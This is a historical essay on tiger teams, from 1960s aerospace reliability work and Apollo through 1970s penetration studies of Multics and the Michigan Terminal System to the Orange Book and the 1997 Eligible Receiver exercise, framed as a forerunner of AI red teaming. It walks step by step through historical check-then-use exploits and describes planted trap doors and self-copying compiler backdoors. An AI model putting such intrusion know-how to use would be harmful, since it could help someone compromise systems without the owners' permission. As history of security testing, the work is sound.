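# Tiger teams in aerospace and computer security as forerunners of AI red teaming

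## Tiger teams in missile and space programmes, to 1970

A tiger team is a small group of specialists assigned to find a system's faults or solve an urgent technical problem. In security work, it is a group that tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. A penetration study is an authorised attempt to defeat a computer system's security controls, which the testers write up for the owner. A red team plays the adversary to test a plan, an organisation or a system. Companies that build AI models now use "red teaming" to mean deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully or break its rules. The name "tiger team" is at least half a century older than that usage. It was in print by 1964 in the American aerospace industry, which had learned over the previous decade that a small fault can destroy a rocket.

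Engineers had unusual reasons to look for faults in a rocket before launch. A rocket flies only once, so nobody can take it apart afterwards to see what went wrong, and unstable combustion can cause an explosion within half a second. *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson's history of how American and European space programmes were managed, singles out vibration as the problem that changed how people worked. Vibration shook joints and electrical connections throughout the vehicle, so no single engineering department was responsible for it. In the 1950s it led to a new discipline, reliability, and strengthened an old one, quality assurance. Inspectors watched and documented each step of manufacture, and the military gave them their own reporting channels so that contractors and officials could not pressure them. Engineers on the Saturn rocket engines went further and set off small bombs in the exhaust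 to make sure that the engine could recover from the disturbance.

### The 1964 definition

Four senior figures in missile and space work sat on a panel at an aerospace reliability conference in 1964: J. R. Dempsey of General Dynamics, which built the Atlas missile; Lieutenant General W. A. Davis of the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division; A. S. Crossfield of North American Aviation; and Walter Williams, an engineer from NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center. *Program Management in Design and Development* (1964) records their answers to a set of standard questions. Because the paper consists of managers' opinions and anecdotes about testing and assurance, it is decent evidence that senior people were talking about tiger teams, though poor evidence of how well the teams worked.

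Williams brought up the term when the panel was asked how to advance reliability on compressed schedules. *Tiger Team*, Barker's short note on the phrase's origin, quotes the definition, which describes the members as "undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists". Barker takes this to mean clever people with a free hand. It probably also means people who are not yet so absorbed in the project that they would hesitate to give a manager unwelcome news. The inspectors' separate reporting channels arose from the same worry. The organisation selects members for "experience, energy, and imagination". Experience helps them recognise faults that have occurred before, imagination helps them anticipate new ones, and energy matters because they have a lot to check in little time.

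A tiger team's job is to "track down relentlessly every possible source of failure" in a spacecraft subsystem or simulation. Because the team looks for possible failures, it works before anything has gone wrong. It also has no natural point at which to stop, since finding some faults does not show that none remain. Limiting the target to a subsystem makes the job small enough for a few people, but the team could then easily miss faults at interfaces, the boundaries where one component meets another. Johnson attributes many spacecraft failures to interfaces, where the faults are often as trivial as a mismatched connector.

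### Who used the term first

Williams did not claim to have invented the phrase. According to Barker, the definition begins "if the term 'tiger team' is unfamiliar to you" and continues "it has been described as". Some of the audience presumably knew the term already, and the description itself may have been second-hand. The term was therefore first used no later than 1964, and possibly much earlier.

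It is hard to establish how much earlier the term was in use. A memoir published in 2007 applies it to tests of the Atlas, the missile that Dempsey's company built. According to the chronology in the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Project MX-1593*, the Atlas design won tentative approval in 1955, and the division that built the missile opened its new plant in May 1958. If the memoir is right about the term as well as the events, missile engineers were probably using it by the late 1950s, but someone writing about fifty years later can easily apply a later term to earlier events. Barker also found a little use of the phrase before the 1960s, and a sharp rise after that, in Google's count of words in printed books. This is weak evidence too, because the count does not distinguish groups of engineers from sports teams called the Tigers.

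The Jargon File, a glossary of hackers' slang, gives the opposite history. Its entry for *tiger team* labels the term American military jargon and gives the "original" meaning as a team that tests security by penetrating it. Such a team might leave a cardboard sign reading "bomb" in a defence installation, or a note inside a safe saying that the codebooks had been stolen. The entry treats the broader meaning, any official group that inspects or deals with urgent problems, as recent.

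That last part cannot be right as it stands, since Williams was using the term for fault-hunters in 1964. The entry may still be right that the security sense came first. Soldiers could have been leaving signs in safes under that name in the 1950s, but the entry gives no date or document, so the engineering sense has the earliest firm date.

### The Phillips review of 1965

The obvious candidate for a tiger team in the next few years is the group that Major General Samuel Phillips, director of the Apollo programme, took to North American Aviation in late 1965. The company was building the Apollo command and service modules and the S-II, the second stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. Both projects were late and over budget.

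The people involved do not seem to have called this group a tiger team, so the label rests on its resemblance to tiger teams. The *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965) refers to a "Management Review" and a "Review Team", and "tiger team" appears in neither the main report nor the accompanying letters. A Senate committee's 1968 account, which NASA has excerpted, calls it a "task force review". *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the spacecraft, refers to "a cadre of analysts".

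The resemblance is partial. Phillips chose people who knew the company's space division and both programmes intimately, and they spent two weeks on site, from 22 November to 6 December. But they worked in formal sub-teams for planning, contracting, engineering, manufacturing and quality, and mostly examined the contractor's management. On the S-II, they found that the company had rescheduled one structural test article five times, delaying it by more than a year in total, and that its cost estimate for ten stages had more than tripled. Programme managers directly controlled less than half of the labour on their programmes. NASA's inspectors were catching large numbers of defects that the company's inspectors had let through. Phillips's team also concluded that the division would do the work better with fewer people.

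Phillips left the remedies to the company, asking its president, Leland Atwood, to report by the end of January 1966 on what he would do. He also recommended holding back an incentive contract for the S-II until the programme was under control, and proposed that the same team return in March. George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, added a harsher letter, saying he had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met". One S-II test stage had left the factory with about 21,000 hours of work outstanding, and the figure had since passed 50,000.

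The review's effect is unclear. North American put a retired Air Force general, Robert Greer, in charge of the S-II, although *Chariots for Apollo* attributes the appointment to Atwood's own awareness of the trouble. In the spring of 1966 Greer's people began intensive test firings in Mississippi. Faulty instruments cut three short in May. The stage then ran for 350 seconds on 20 May, but caught fire in two places on 25 May. Three days later a hydrogen tank exploded and injured five people. In October Atwood was still telling Mueller that the spacecraft's environmental control system threatened the schedule for the first crewed flight.

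After a fire in an Apollo command module killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, it emerged that NASA's administrator, James Webb, had apparently not known of the report and so could not have acted on its findings. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo on the affair, judges that the report had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had not kept Congress fully informed. It would therefore be wrong to say that Phillips's team predicted the disaster.

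A smaller case from the same period is closer to what Williams had in mind, because it involved tracing a technical fault rather than reviewing schedules and staffing. Rolf Lanzkron, a NASA manager in Houston, spent much of his time on troubled subsystems. He once went to Sperry in Phoenix, where technicians could no longer get the grease off gyroscope bearings. They had cleaned the bearings with a household detergent for years. Lanzkron and Sperry's own troubleshooters eventually found that Procter & Gamble had put a new additive in the detergent to make it better for washing dishes.

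### Apollo 13

The team most often linked with the name worked on Apollo 13. In April 1970, almost 56 hours into the flight, an oxygen tank exploded in the service module, which carried the spacecraft's main supplies. The fuel cells needed oxygen to make electricity, so the attached command module would soon lose power. The crew of three moved into the lunar module and used it as a lifeboat. But the lunar module had no heat shield, so to survive re-entry they would have to return to the command module and restart it. By then, its own power would come only from three batteries. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, puts their capacity at 120 ampere-hours, all of it needed for re-entry.

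Flight controllers worked in four shifts, each named after a colour, and Gene Kranz led the White Team. NASA's *Mission Operations Report Apollo 13* (1970) records that the White Team handed over its consoles at about 57 hours and moved to another room to study the recorded data and plan the lunar module's use of power. The team came back to run the engine burn that sped up the return, then left the rotation from hour 82 to hour 135. Because three other teams could cover the consoles, the White Team, which had trained for re-entry, could spend two full days writing new procedures for it and then carry them out.

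The restart plan began with a power budget. According to an Oxford University Press blog post (2020) that draws on engineers' recollections, they started with the electricity needed in the last minutes of the flight and worked backward minute by minute. The command module had been shut down 58 hours 40 minutes into the flight with 99 ampere-hours left in its batteries, and the crew raised this to 118 by charging them from the lunar module's batteries. At landing, according to NASA's figures, 29 ampere-hours remained. The restart and descent had therefore used about 89, and without the recharge about 10 would have remained.

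*Day 6, part 2*, an annotated transcript of the radio traffic by Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues (2020), shows that the checklist set the order of the switches in fine detail. It began six and a half hours before re-entry, with the lunar module still feeding one of the command module's two main circuits. An early step turned on particular floodlights only to balance the load between the circuits. Another cut power to the re-entry monitor until the crew needed it. The astronaut Ken Mattingly read the list up from Houston one line at a time, and Jack Swigert wrote it down and read each line back. Swigert estimated that the command module was at about 45 degrees Fahrenheit. The reading had started late, partly because Mission Control was short of copies, and the commander, Jim Lovell, had complained that the crew needed time to study the procedures and sleep.

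Kranz's team had help. Vance Brand, who was on the radio before Mattingly, told Swigert that it had taken "a lot of people" to devise the procedure and that others had been testing it. A photograph in Universe Today's *Even More Things That Saved Apollo 13* shows the group that worked on electrical power, including managers from Grumman and Rockwell, which built the two craft. A great many of the recovery procedures also came from work done before the flight, according to the operations report. Engineers had been studying the use of the lunar module as a lifeboat for several years, though never for an emergency this bad.

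The flight directors' narrative of Apollo 13, completed within two weeks of the landing, uses the name "White Team" throughout. Henry Cooper calls the checklist engineers the "Tiger Team" in *Thirteen*, his book about the flight.

### Faults, emergencies and opponents

Kranz's engineers were responding to a failure that had already happened. They knew what they had to produce and by when, and they knew from the splashdown that it had worked. The specialists in Williams's definition would have had to find failures before they happened, with no way of knowing when they had finished. Before Apollo 13 launched, that kind of search missed a possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem, damaged wire insulation inside a tank. The explosion started when a routine stir of the tank ignited the insulation, and the board that investigated the accident faulted the way the tank had been tested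 before launch.

In both jobs, nobody was trying to make the spacecraft fail. According to Johnson, the early Moon probe Ranger 3 most likely failed because a loose metal particle floated between two adjacent wires and shorted them. Engineers responded by coating exposed pins, moving live wires apart and assembling spacecraft in clean rooms. These measures make such an accident less likely even if someone misses a pin, because a particle would reach that pin only by chance, whereas an intruder looks for whatever was left unprotected. Protecting nine entrances out of ten may therefore be worth very little against an intruder, and a long record of trouble-free operation is mainly evidence that nobody capable has tried to get in. The teams that left notes in safes faced this problem, as did the teams that the American military was using by 1972 to break into its own computers.

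## Breaking into time-sharing computers, 1967 to 1974

Early computers usually ran one program at a time, which made secrets fairly easy to protect. Operators could run a classified job, remove its tapes and clear the machine before the next one. They could no longer do this with the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, which many people used at once. Several users' programs and data shared one memory, and only the operating system kept them apart. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, add that people now worked at terminals in other rooms or buildings, where neither the operators nor other users could see them.

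Manufacturers had already built in some protection against accidents, because a faulty program could otherwise overwrite another program's data. But Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference in 1967 that a military system had to treat its users' programs as hostile. He therefore considered blocking illegal reading as important as blocking illegal writing, though some machines on the market blocked only the writing. By then the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the military, had done some penetration studies of early time-sharing systems for the government.

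Willis Ware of RAND chaired a Defense Department task force on computer security from October 1967. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, ed., 1970), applied the rule for paper documents to computer files, so a user cleared for Secret could read files marked Secret or lower. The task force saw that this would be hard to enforce because a calculated result could be more sensitive than its inputs, and nobody could test an operating system under every possible condition. Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division later complained that the report listed problems and offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned another study.

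The Air Force had a financial reason to want a computer it could trust to keep Secret and Top Secret work apart. Without one, it bought separate machines, ran classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the highest level of data on the system. Schell's new panel estimated that these practices made each system about 40 percent more expensive and cost roughly $100 million a year in all. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted to serve people with different clearances from one machine and encouraged them to write their own programs. This combination was especially dangerous because a user who can program the machine can try to take it over.

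### The Anderson report

James Anderson, a computer consultant, wrote up the panel's conclusions in October 1972. His *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) calls the new danger the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who attacks the system from inside. Guards, locks and encrypted telephone lines do little to stop such a person.

From July 1971 to August 1972, groups from the intelligence agencies tested a Defense Intelligence Agency system and gained control of it from a remote terminal. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* quotes an account that calls the test "a disaster" for the agency. Anderson refers to such groups as "tiger teams" without explaining the phrase, so Air Force readers presumably knew it. An Air Force general had sat on the 1964 panel at which Williams defined it for spacecraft engineers. The phrase could plausibly have passed directly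 from spacecraft engineering to computer security, though Anderson does not say where it came from.

The panel doubted the value of tiger teams as tests of security. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, so a weak team can make a bad system look good. Even if the owner corrects every flaw the team reports, it may have missed others. If the team fails to get in, the system's security is still "unknown".

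According to Anderson, no known tiger team had yet failed. This was strong evidence that the computers of the day were insecure, even allowing for failed attempts that the panel may not have heard about. It also limited how useful the tests were to buyers, since a test that every system fails does not show which one is most secure.

The panel did use the break-ins as evidence of how cheap an attack was. It compared what the owner of one type of system would spend on security with what an attacker would then spend to defeat it:

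| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As supplied | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of it rebuilt | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | "blocked" |

The $3,000 covers up to a month's work by someone who knows the system, plus computer time. Repairs cost the owner half a million dollars but raise the attacker's cost by only $5,000, because the panel assumed that at least one undiscovered flaw would remain and that an analyst could find it within three months. The panel may have overestimated the effort an attacker would need. After one successful penetration, the user and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 person-years including testing. A second attack then succeeded with less than one person-week of effort.

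The bottom row is less trustworthy because it is a prediction about a kind of system that nobody had built, made by a panel that was recommending an $8 million programme to build a prototype.

### The reference monitor

The panel instead proposed designing a system whose security could be demonstrated. Its central idea, which MacKenzie and Pottinger credit to Schell, was a part of the system called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what the program's user may do.

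The monitor has to meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, or an attacker can disable it. The system must always invoke it, because an attacker could use any route around the checks. It must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can be sure it meets the first two conditions.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, including when it was doing work for the user. The check was therefore not always invoked. Even if the operating system is counted as doing the checking itself at those moments, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was not safe from tampering either, since several teams had already broken in. The first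 two criticisms do not require anyone to find a particular flaw, so they depend less on the investigators' skill than a penetration study does.

The panel acknowledged that the idea leaves out a good deal. A reference monitor cannot help if the system has mistaken one user for another. The panel also assumed that the hardware worked properly, and remarked that hardware faults had not yet affected security much. The design also requires trust in the monitor's programmers, so the panel wanted people with security clearances to write it in a secure environment.

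### The Multics evaluation

Multics was the most promising system to build on. MIT had helped develop this time-sharing system since the mid-1960s, Honeywell now sold it, and its designers had made security a goal from the start. The Air Force asked Honeywell to take on a project to improve that security, but Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. Karger and Schell wrote in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that they evaluated Multics to provide evidence that it needed significant improvements.

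Paul Karger, an Air Force lieutenant, worked with Schell from March 1972 to June 1973, and the Air Force published their results a year later as *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974). Besides looking for flaws, they wanted to know whether a reference monitor was practical for Multics and what interim improvements would help. They had less than half of one person's time, so they aimed to find one flaw each in the hardware, the software and the procedures, such as the handling of passwords and software updates. This was a sensible way to persuade Honeywell, but it could not show how many flaws there were.

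They tried to read or change sensitive data without the system's staff noticing, as a real spy would. They developed each attack on a Honeywell 645 computer at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, then carried it out on the 645 at MIT. Van Vleck, a Multics designer who looked after the MIT system, calls the group a "tiger team" in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*. At a meeting at Honeywell, the team handed him a slip of paper with his password on it.

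Karger and Schell themselves used the phrase "tiger team" only to warn that such a team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none.

### One flaw, step by step

Multics ran programs in "rings" with different privileges. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, and ordinary users' programs ran in ring 4. A user's program often had to call a ring 0 program, which stored its answer at an address the user supplied. Ring 0 programs could write almost anywhere, so without a check, a malicious user could have supplied the address of protected data and had it overwritten. Software called the argument validator therefore first checked that the user had permission to write to that address.

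The attack relied on an indirect address, which tells the computer to look up the real address in another memory location. The 645 allowed a variant that moved on to the next entry each time a program followed it. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker prepares two entries. One leads to the attacker's own data and the next leads to protected data.
2. The validator follows the indirect address, arrives at the attacker's own data and approves the request.
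3. By following the address, the validator has moved it on to the next entry.
4. The ring 0 program follows the same address, arrives at the protected data and writes there.

The designers had anticipated a similar problem. The validator copied the list of addresses into ring 0 before checking it, so that another program could not alter the list in the meantime. This did not help, because the validator's own check caused the change.

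MIT closed the hole in February 1973, independently of the evaluation, by forbidding that kind of address. Karger and Schell confirmed the attack on the Rome computer, which did not yet have the fix. They thought the fix stopped this trick but did not solve the general problem, and they seem to have been right. According to Van Vleck, MIT researchers searched the core of Multics that year for places where a program checked something and then used it later, and they found at least eight more exploitable flaws.

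The other two software flaws came from a change meant to make Multics faster. Its developers had moved a privileged error-handling program from ring 0 into the user's ring, although the code that protected it had been meant only to catch mistakes. Karger and Schell found that they could make the program jump to an instruction of their choice or overwrite something important when it saved its data. One early attempt, based on an out-of-date listing, crashed the system, and the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

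Once they could write to protected memory, they could change the system's record of who they were and pass as any user, including the system administrator. The list of logged-in users still showed their real names. The password file, a traditional target for intruders, was of little further use to them, since anyone who could reach it could probably read every other file too.

### The hardware tester

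To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program called the "subverter". About once a minute, it ran one of 22 tests, most of which attempted something the machine should refuse. In 1,100 hours, it made nearly 70,000 attempts and found no random failures in the security hardware. If such failures occur at a steady average rate, this result gives 95 percent confidence that they happen less than about once in 370 hours, though no tiger team can offer a comparable figure for deliberate attacks.

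While experimenting with the subverter, Karger and Schell noticed that a sequence of instructions, placed in exactly the right locations, made the hardware skip its access check. Honeywell told them informally that engineers had introduced the error when they modified MIT's machine, and had then made the same modification everywhere else. Karger and Schell blamed carelessness rather than the basic design.

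This was a design error in the modification, and a low rate of random failure does not protect against an attacker who knows about such an error. The discovery also shows that the Anderson panel was too relaxed about hardware.

### What the break-ins cost

Karger and Schell divided their costs into identifying a weakness, confirming it, and writing convenient tools to exploit it. They used 257 staff hours and $1,560 of computer time, or about $4,500 in total at the Anderson panel's rate of $2,000 a month for an analyst. With that, they found several flaws in what was probably the most secure system on the market. Identifying the three software flaws took two hours in all. The other 255 hours went to the rest of the work, including the hardware flaw, the tools and the procedural attacks.

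These figures are estimates because nobody kept accounts during the work, and the authors thought the true costs were probably somewhat lower. The figures exclude the time spent writing the subverter and working out how to reverse the password scrambling.

The attackers were unusually well prepared. They had listings of the programs and a second Multics system to rehearse on. Both had also worked on Multics at MIT, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate. Someone without this preparation would surely have needed more than two hours, which is what Anderson meant by saying that results depend on the team. But any user of the MIT system could read the source code, and Karger and Schell say that they used no privileged accounts there, so a foreign intelligence service could presumably have found somebody with similar experience.

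Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, did the work of the argument validator in hardware, which stopped the attacks described above. Karger and Schell soon found new ones. The system kept two entries for a program reserved for administrators, and only one carried the restriction. They found, confirmed and exploited this flaw in less than five hours. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by sending an unauthorised message to the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. The message quoted a Honeywell press release which wrongly stated that the Air Force had certified Multics as secure. Honeywell did not work out how they had done it until March 1974. *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), circulated in February 1974, still listed holes that MIT had verified but not yet closed.

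The evaluation led Honeywell to add controls for classified data to Multics, as Karger and Schell had wanted. They had judged that Multics could handle Secret and Top Secret work together if every user had a clearance, but that it was not safe to let uncleared users in. According to Van Vleck, the Pentagon centre eventually installed six Multics machines, all with cleared users, and kept data of more than one classification level on two of them. This was less than the Air Force had originally hoped for. In 1974, Ring 0 contained about 44,000 lines of code, which was too much to verify. Much of that code was unrelated to security, but nobody ever rebuilt the commercial system around a smaller core.

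### The trap door

Karger and Schell also tested whether an attacker could corrupt Multics before it reached a customer. They used a trap door, hidden code that gives its author access in response to a secret trigger. On the 645, they posed as the staff who maintained the program library, altered the stored copies of one routine, and reset the dates that would have revealed the change. The trap door opened only for a 72-bit password. Trying every possible password at a million a second would take about 150 million years, so ordinary testing had essentially no chance of setting it off.

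That trap door never reached customers because Honeywell was retiring the 645. They put another into the 6180 development system at MIT, and this time Karger and Schell confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon. It was harmless as installed, though changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their 1974 report contained a brief hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when auditors conducting an intensive security review of a Multics system at General Motors noticed an odd error response. Van Vleck wrote that no back door was ever discovered in a 6180 Multics, but the people who planted this one are better witnesses on that point.

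In 2002 Karger and Schell called quality testing and authorised hacking "utterly useless" for detecting this kind of trap door. They still saw some use in such work because it can find other flaws for the owner to repair, and Karger was by then at an IBM laboratory that did it.

Reading the source code would not reveal every trap door either. The Pentagon required Honeywell to supply the source so that it could rebuild Multics itself with a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. But Karger and Schell had pointed out that a trap door hidden in the compiler could insert others into the operating system and copy itself into each new version of the compiler. They estimated that this would take perhaps five times as much effort as their own attacks. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

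## From tiger teams to red teams, 1973 to 2017

The Anderson panel had complained that a tiger team's results depend on who is on the team. Clark Weissman, a member of that panel, worked at the System Development Corporation (SDC), a software company that had grown out of RAND. In 1973 he described the flaw hypothesis method, a procedure for penetration studies that SDC had developed while testing its clients' computers. The method still needed talented people, but it gave them a way to organise the search and record what they had checked. Universities still teach it, and UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) sets out much the same steps.

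### The flaw hypothesis method

The method treats each suspected flaw as a hypothesis to confirm or reject. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes how a team of about four people would work:

1. **Study the system.** The team reads the design documents and the code, and learns how operators run the machine, until it understands how the system is meant to protect itself.
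2. **List suspected flaws.** In brainstorming sessions, members propose flaws and write each one on a sheet. They get ideas from flaws in similar systems, from vague parts of the design, and from assumptions that a user could make false.
3. **Test them.** The team ranks the sheets by how likely the flaw is, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to check. Members settle most cases by reading the code and run a live attack only when they need to.
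4. **Generalise.** The team asks whether a confirmed flaw is one instance of a wider mistake. If so, it looks for other instances, which sends it back to the second step.

In Weissman's version, the team then recommends repairs. On a weakly protected system, he expected four people to write about 1,000 sheets in six months, check the most promising 400 and confirm 50 to 100 flaws. That is one flaw for every week or two of one person's work. One group that used the method on an IBM operating system was much faster, reporting more than twenty flaws in under ten hours of work.

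Weissman wanted testers to look for flaws rather than "booty", such as a dummy secret file. In the early 1980s, an agency gave a team a week to reach such a file. Within an hour the team had found the flaws it expected and altered the operating system to get around the access controls. The alteration was off by a few bytes and caused an endless printout, a problem the team fixed from another terminal while the agency's observer watched. The agency then stopped the test. It knew it was vulnerable but still needed a proper study to find out where. Lecture slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) likewise place the value of a penetration study in its documentation and conclusions, whether or not the break-in succeeds.

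### The Michigan Terminal System

In 1980, twelve members of a graduate class at the University of Michigan, including Hebbard and Fishman, published *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, an unusually full account of the method in use. The university's computing centre had invited them to attack its time-sharing system, which had about 25,000 user accounts. The centre gave them all the documentation and code listings, and its staff lectured them on how the system worked. The students had used the system for years but had no training in penetration. They had one semester, and they had to attack as ordinary users, without tricking the staff or breaking into the building.

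For each user's job, the system kept a block of memory called the system segment, which recorded the user's identity, privileges and charges. Users' programs could not write there, but system routines working on their behalf could. Before such a routine stored its results, it checked that every address the user had supplied lay in the user's own memory. The students got around this check with a routine that reads a line of text and returns the line's number and length:

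1. The attacker supplies a list of addresses where the routine should store its results. They all lie in the attacker's own memory, as does the list itself.
2. The routine checks the addresses and approves them.
3. The routine stores the line number at one of these addresses, which is the place in the list that holds the address for the line length. The attacker has chosen a line number that is also an address in the system segment.
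4. The routine stores the line length at the altered address, inside the system segment.

The attacker also chooses the length of the line, and so controls what the routine writes. Changing one particular bit in the segment let an attacker turn off the protection system.

As with the Multics argument validator, the flaw was the gap between checking an address and using it. The students found essentially the same flaw in several other routines. They realised that anyone who could write to the system segment could take over the machine, so they skipped code that an attacker could exploit only after gaining that access and looked for other ways to gain it.

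They found several, as well as ways to get free computer time, read passwords left in shared memory and crash the machine. The file system withstood every direct attack, but an attacker could get around it by taking over the whole machine.

Hebbard and colleagues concluded that the system compared well with others of its kind and, now that the known flaws were fixed, gave its users "excellent security". This seems too generous, because by their own account they were finding flaws at an increasing rate until time ran out. Part of the increase surely came from their growing skill, but a search that ends while the rate is still rising is poor evidence that few flaws remain.

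### Patching or proof

The students referred to the "long-range futility" of patching holes and suggested spending more on detecting intruders and recovering from attacks. Roger Schell went further in 1979, arguing that designers had to build security in from the start because repairing flaws one at a time could not make a finished system secure.

Weissman conceded much of this. He also accepted the Anderson panel's point that testing cannot show a system to be flawless, but he replied that most progress is incremental and that products improve as new versions fix old flaws. People also had to decide what to do with the computers they already had. The National Bureau of Standards (1976) reported general agreement that an experienced programmer who knew a system in great detail could break the security of most current operating systems. Owners of these systems could not wait for a provably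 secure replacement, and they could afford a penetration study.

The two sides therefore mostly disagreed about where to spend money. Schell's side had begun trying to show that the alternative was practical. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE were working on a version of Multics with a much smaller core. According to Van Vleck, their prototypes suggested that they could halve the core, though the system would run noticeably slower.

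According to Karger and Schell, Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the Air Force's computer security work, including this project, in August 1976. Van Vleck attributes the order to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which may have been the level above. Karger and Schell call the work successful and inexpensive, but Schell had started the project and was not a neutral judge. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) gives the project's aim as making a security audit feasible. The work stopped before anyone found out whether a provably secure Multics would have been fast enough to sell.

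### The Orange Book

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, combined the two approaches. A new computer security centre within the NSA, with Schell as deputy director, published it in August 1983. It set out ratings from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

From B2 upwards, a manufacturer had to build the system around a reference monitor, document how the design enforced a stated security policy, and submit the result to penetration testing. An A1 system also needed a mathematical proof that its top-level specification satisfied the policy. The proof did not extend to the code, so the manufacturer had to show separately that the code matched the specification. Penetration testers could look for mistakes at any of these steps, as well as in the hardware and the operators' procedures,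 which the proof did not cover either. Even for the C ratings, the Department of Defense wanted testers who knew the flaw hypothesis method or an equivalent.

The centre's senior staff had modelled the B2 requirements on Multics, and Van Vleck quotes one of them, Marvin Schaefer, as saying that they expected testers to break into it more than once. Testing ran from February to July 1984. The team listed 106 possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70. About three-quarters of the confirmed flaws were not exploitable, but five gave an attacker complete control of the system.

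Olin Sibert, a Multics expert on the team, had been confident they would find nothing serious. After the first day's brainstorming, he wrote an attack that disguised a fake directory entry as a file name and gave him a way into ring 0. He demonstrated it the next day.

These results partly support both sides of the argument. Ten years after Karger and Schell's study, and after much repair work, an expert could still break in within a day. But most of the flaws were simple programming errors, and none came from the design. Sibert recalled that they were not easy to find and that the whole search took one or two person-years.

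Honeywell fixed all but the trivial flaws, and Multics received its B2 rating on 1 September 1985. Weissman held that a repaired system needed the whole penetration test again, but Sibert did not remember the team deliberately retesting after the fixes. The rating was therefore evidence of a sound design and repairs to known flaws, but much weaker evidence that a new team would have failed to break in. It also brought Honeywell little commercial benefit, because the product was cancelled in June 1986, the same month the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report of Honeywell Multics* (1986) came out.

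### Where "red team" came from

By this time "penetration" was the usual word for such work. The Multics evaluators did "penetration testing", and Weissman, writing in the early 1990s, called his testers a "penetration team". The term "red team", which AI companies later adopted, came from Cold War gaming, in which a red team played the Soviet side against an American blue team. A red team in a game takes on an opponent's aims and responds to the other side's moves. Weissman's testers also had to pose as either an insider or an outsider, but this choice mainly determined which attacks they would try.

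The term "red team" had reached computer security by June 1997. That month, *Eligible Receiver 97-1* (1997), a set of Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing slides, listed "CNA Red Teams" (CNA stands for computer network attack) for use in later exercises. The slides don't explain the phrase, so it was presumably already familiar, as "tiger team" had been to Anderson's readers in 1972.

Karger and Schell wrote of a "tiger team" in 1974, but by 2002 they were writing about penetration testing and "ethical hacking". This suggests that penetration testers took over the tiger team's job of finding security holes, while red teams brought a different job from military gaming. "Red team" therefore does not seem to have simply replaced "tiger team", though the evidence is thin and people used the names loosely. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing on Solar Sunrise, a series of real break-ins, uses "Red Team"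 for a group with the defensive job of working out how the intruders' attacks functioned.

The term "tiger team" meanwhile survived outside security. From 1989 to 1992, the US Energy Department sent tiger teams to 35 of its sites to check whether they were complying with the rules. The inspectors did not play adversaries, and their work was more like Phillips's review of North American Aviation than a break-in. The Jargon File described the broader meaning of "tiger team" as recent, and may have been referring to inspections like these.

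### Eligible Receiver

The slides came from an exercise that the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran without warning the defenders. According to their message *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation* (1997), a crisis team began round-the-clock duty for the exercise on 9 June 1997. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies towards those countries, and a blue team from several agencies advised on the response.

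Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) reports that the attackers used equipment anyone could buy and tools commonly available on the internet. Their attack on power grids and emergency telephone lines was only a tabletop game, as Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains, so claims that they took control of the grids are wrong. They did break into the computers of US Pacific Command, and seriously degraded the military's ability to command its forces. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the blue team was "on the run" by the third day and that the attackers had used only about 30 percent of what they had. Much of the public account comes from Abernethy and other participants who have campaigned to declassify the exercise and have some reason to stress how badly the defence did.

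Some of the work that followed was ordinary repair. The NSA soon passed about 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the Defense Department's networks, and expected to finish by August. The exercise also revealed problems that reading code could not have. Byron, a Marine general, reported that it was hard to tell a crime from an attack by another state, so it was hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond.

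The Solar Sunrise break-ins followed within months. The intruders were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the break-ins confirmed the exercise's findings that legal questions were unresolved and that there was no effective warning system. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up a joint task force to defend its networks, and the task force eventually became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle says that the exercise led directly to the task force, though a real intrusion so soon afterwards must have contributed too.

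### From testing to attack

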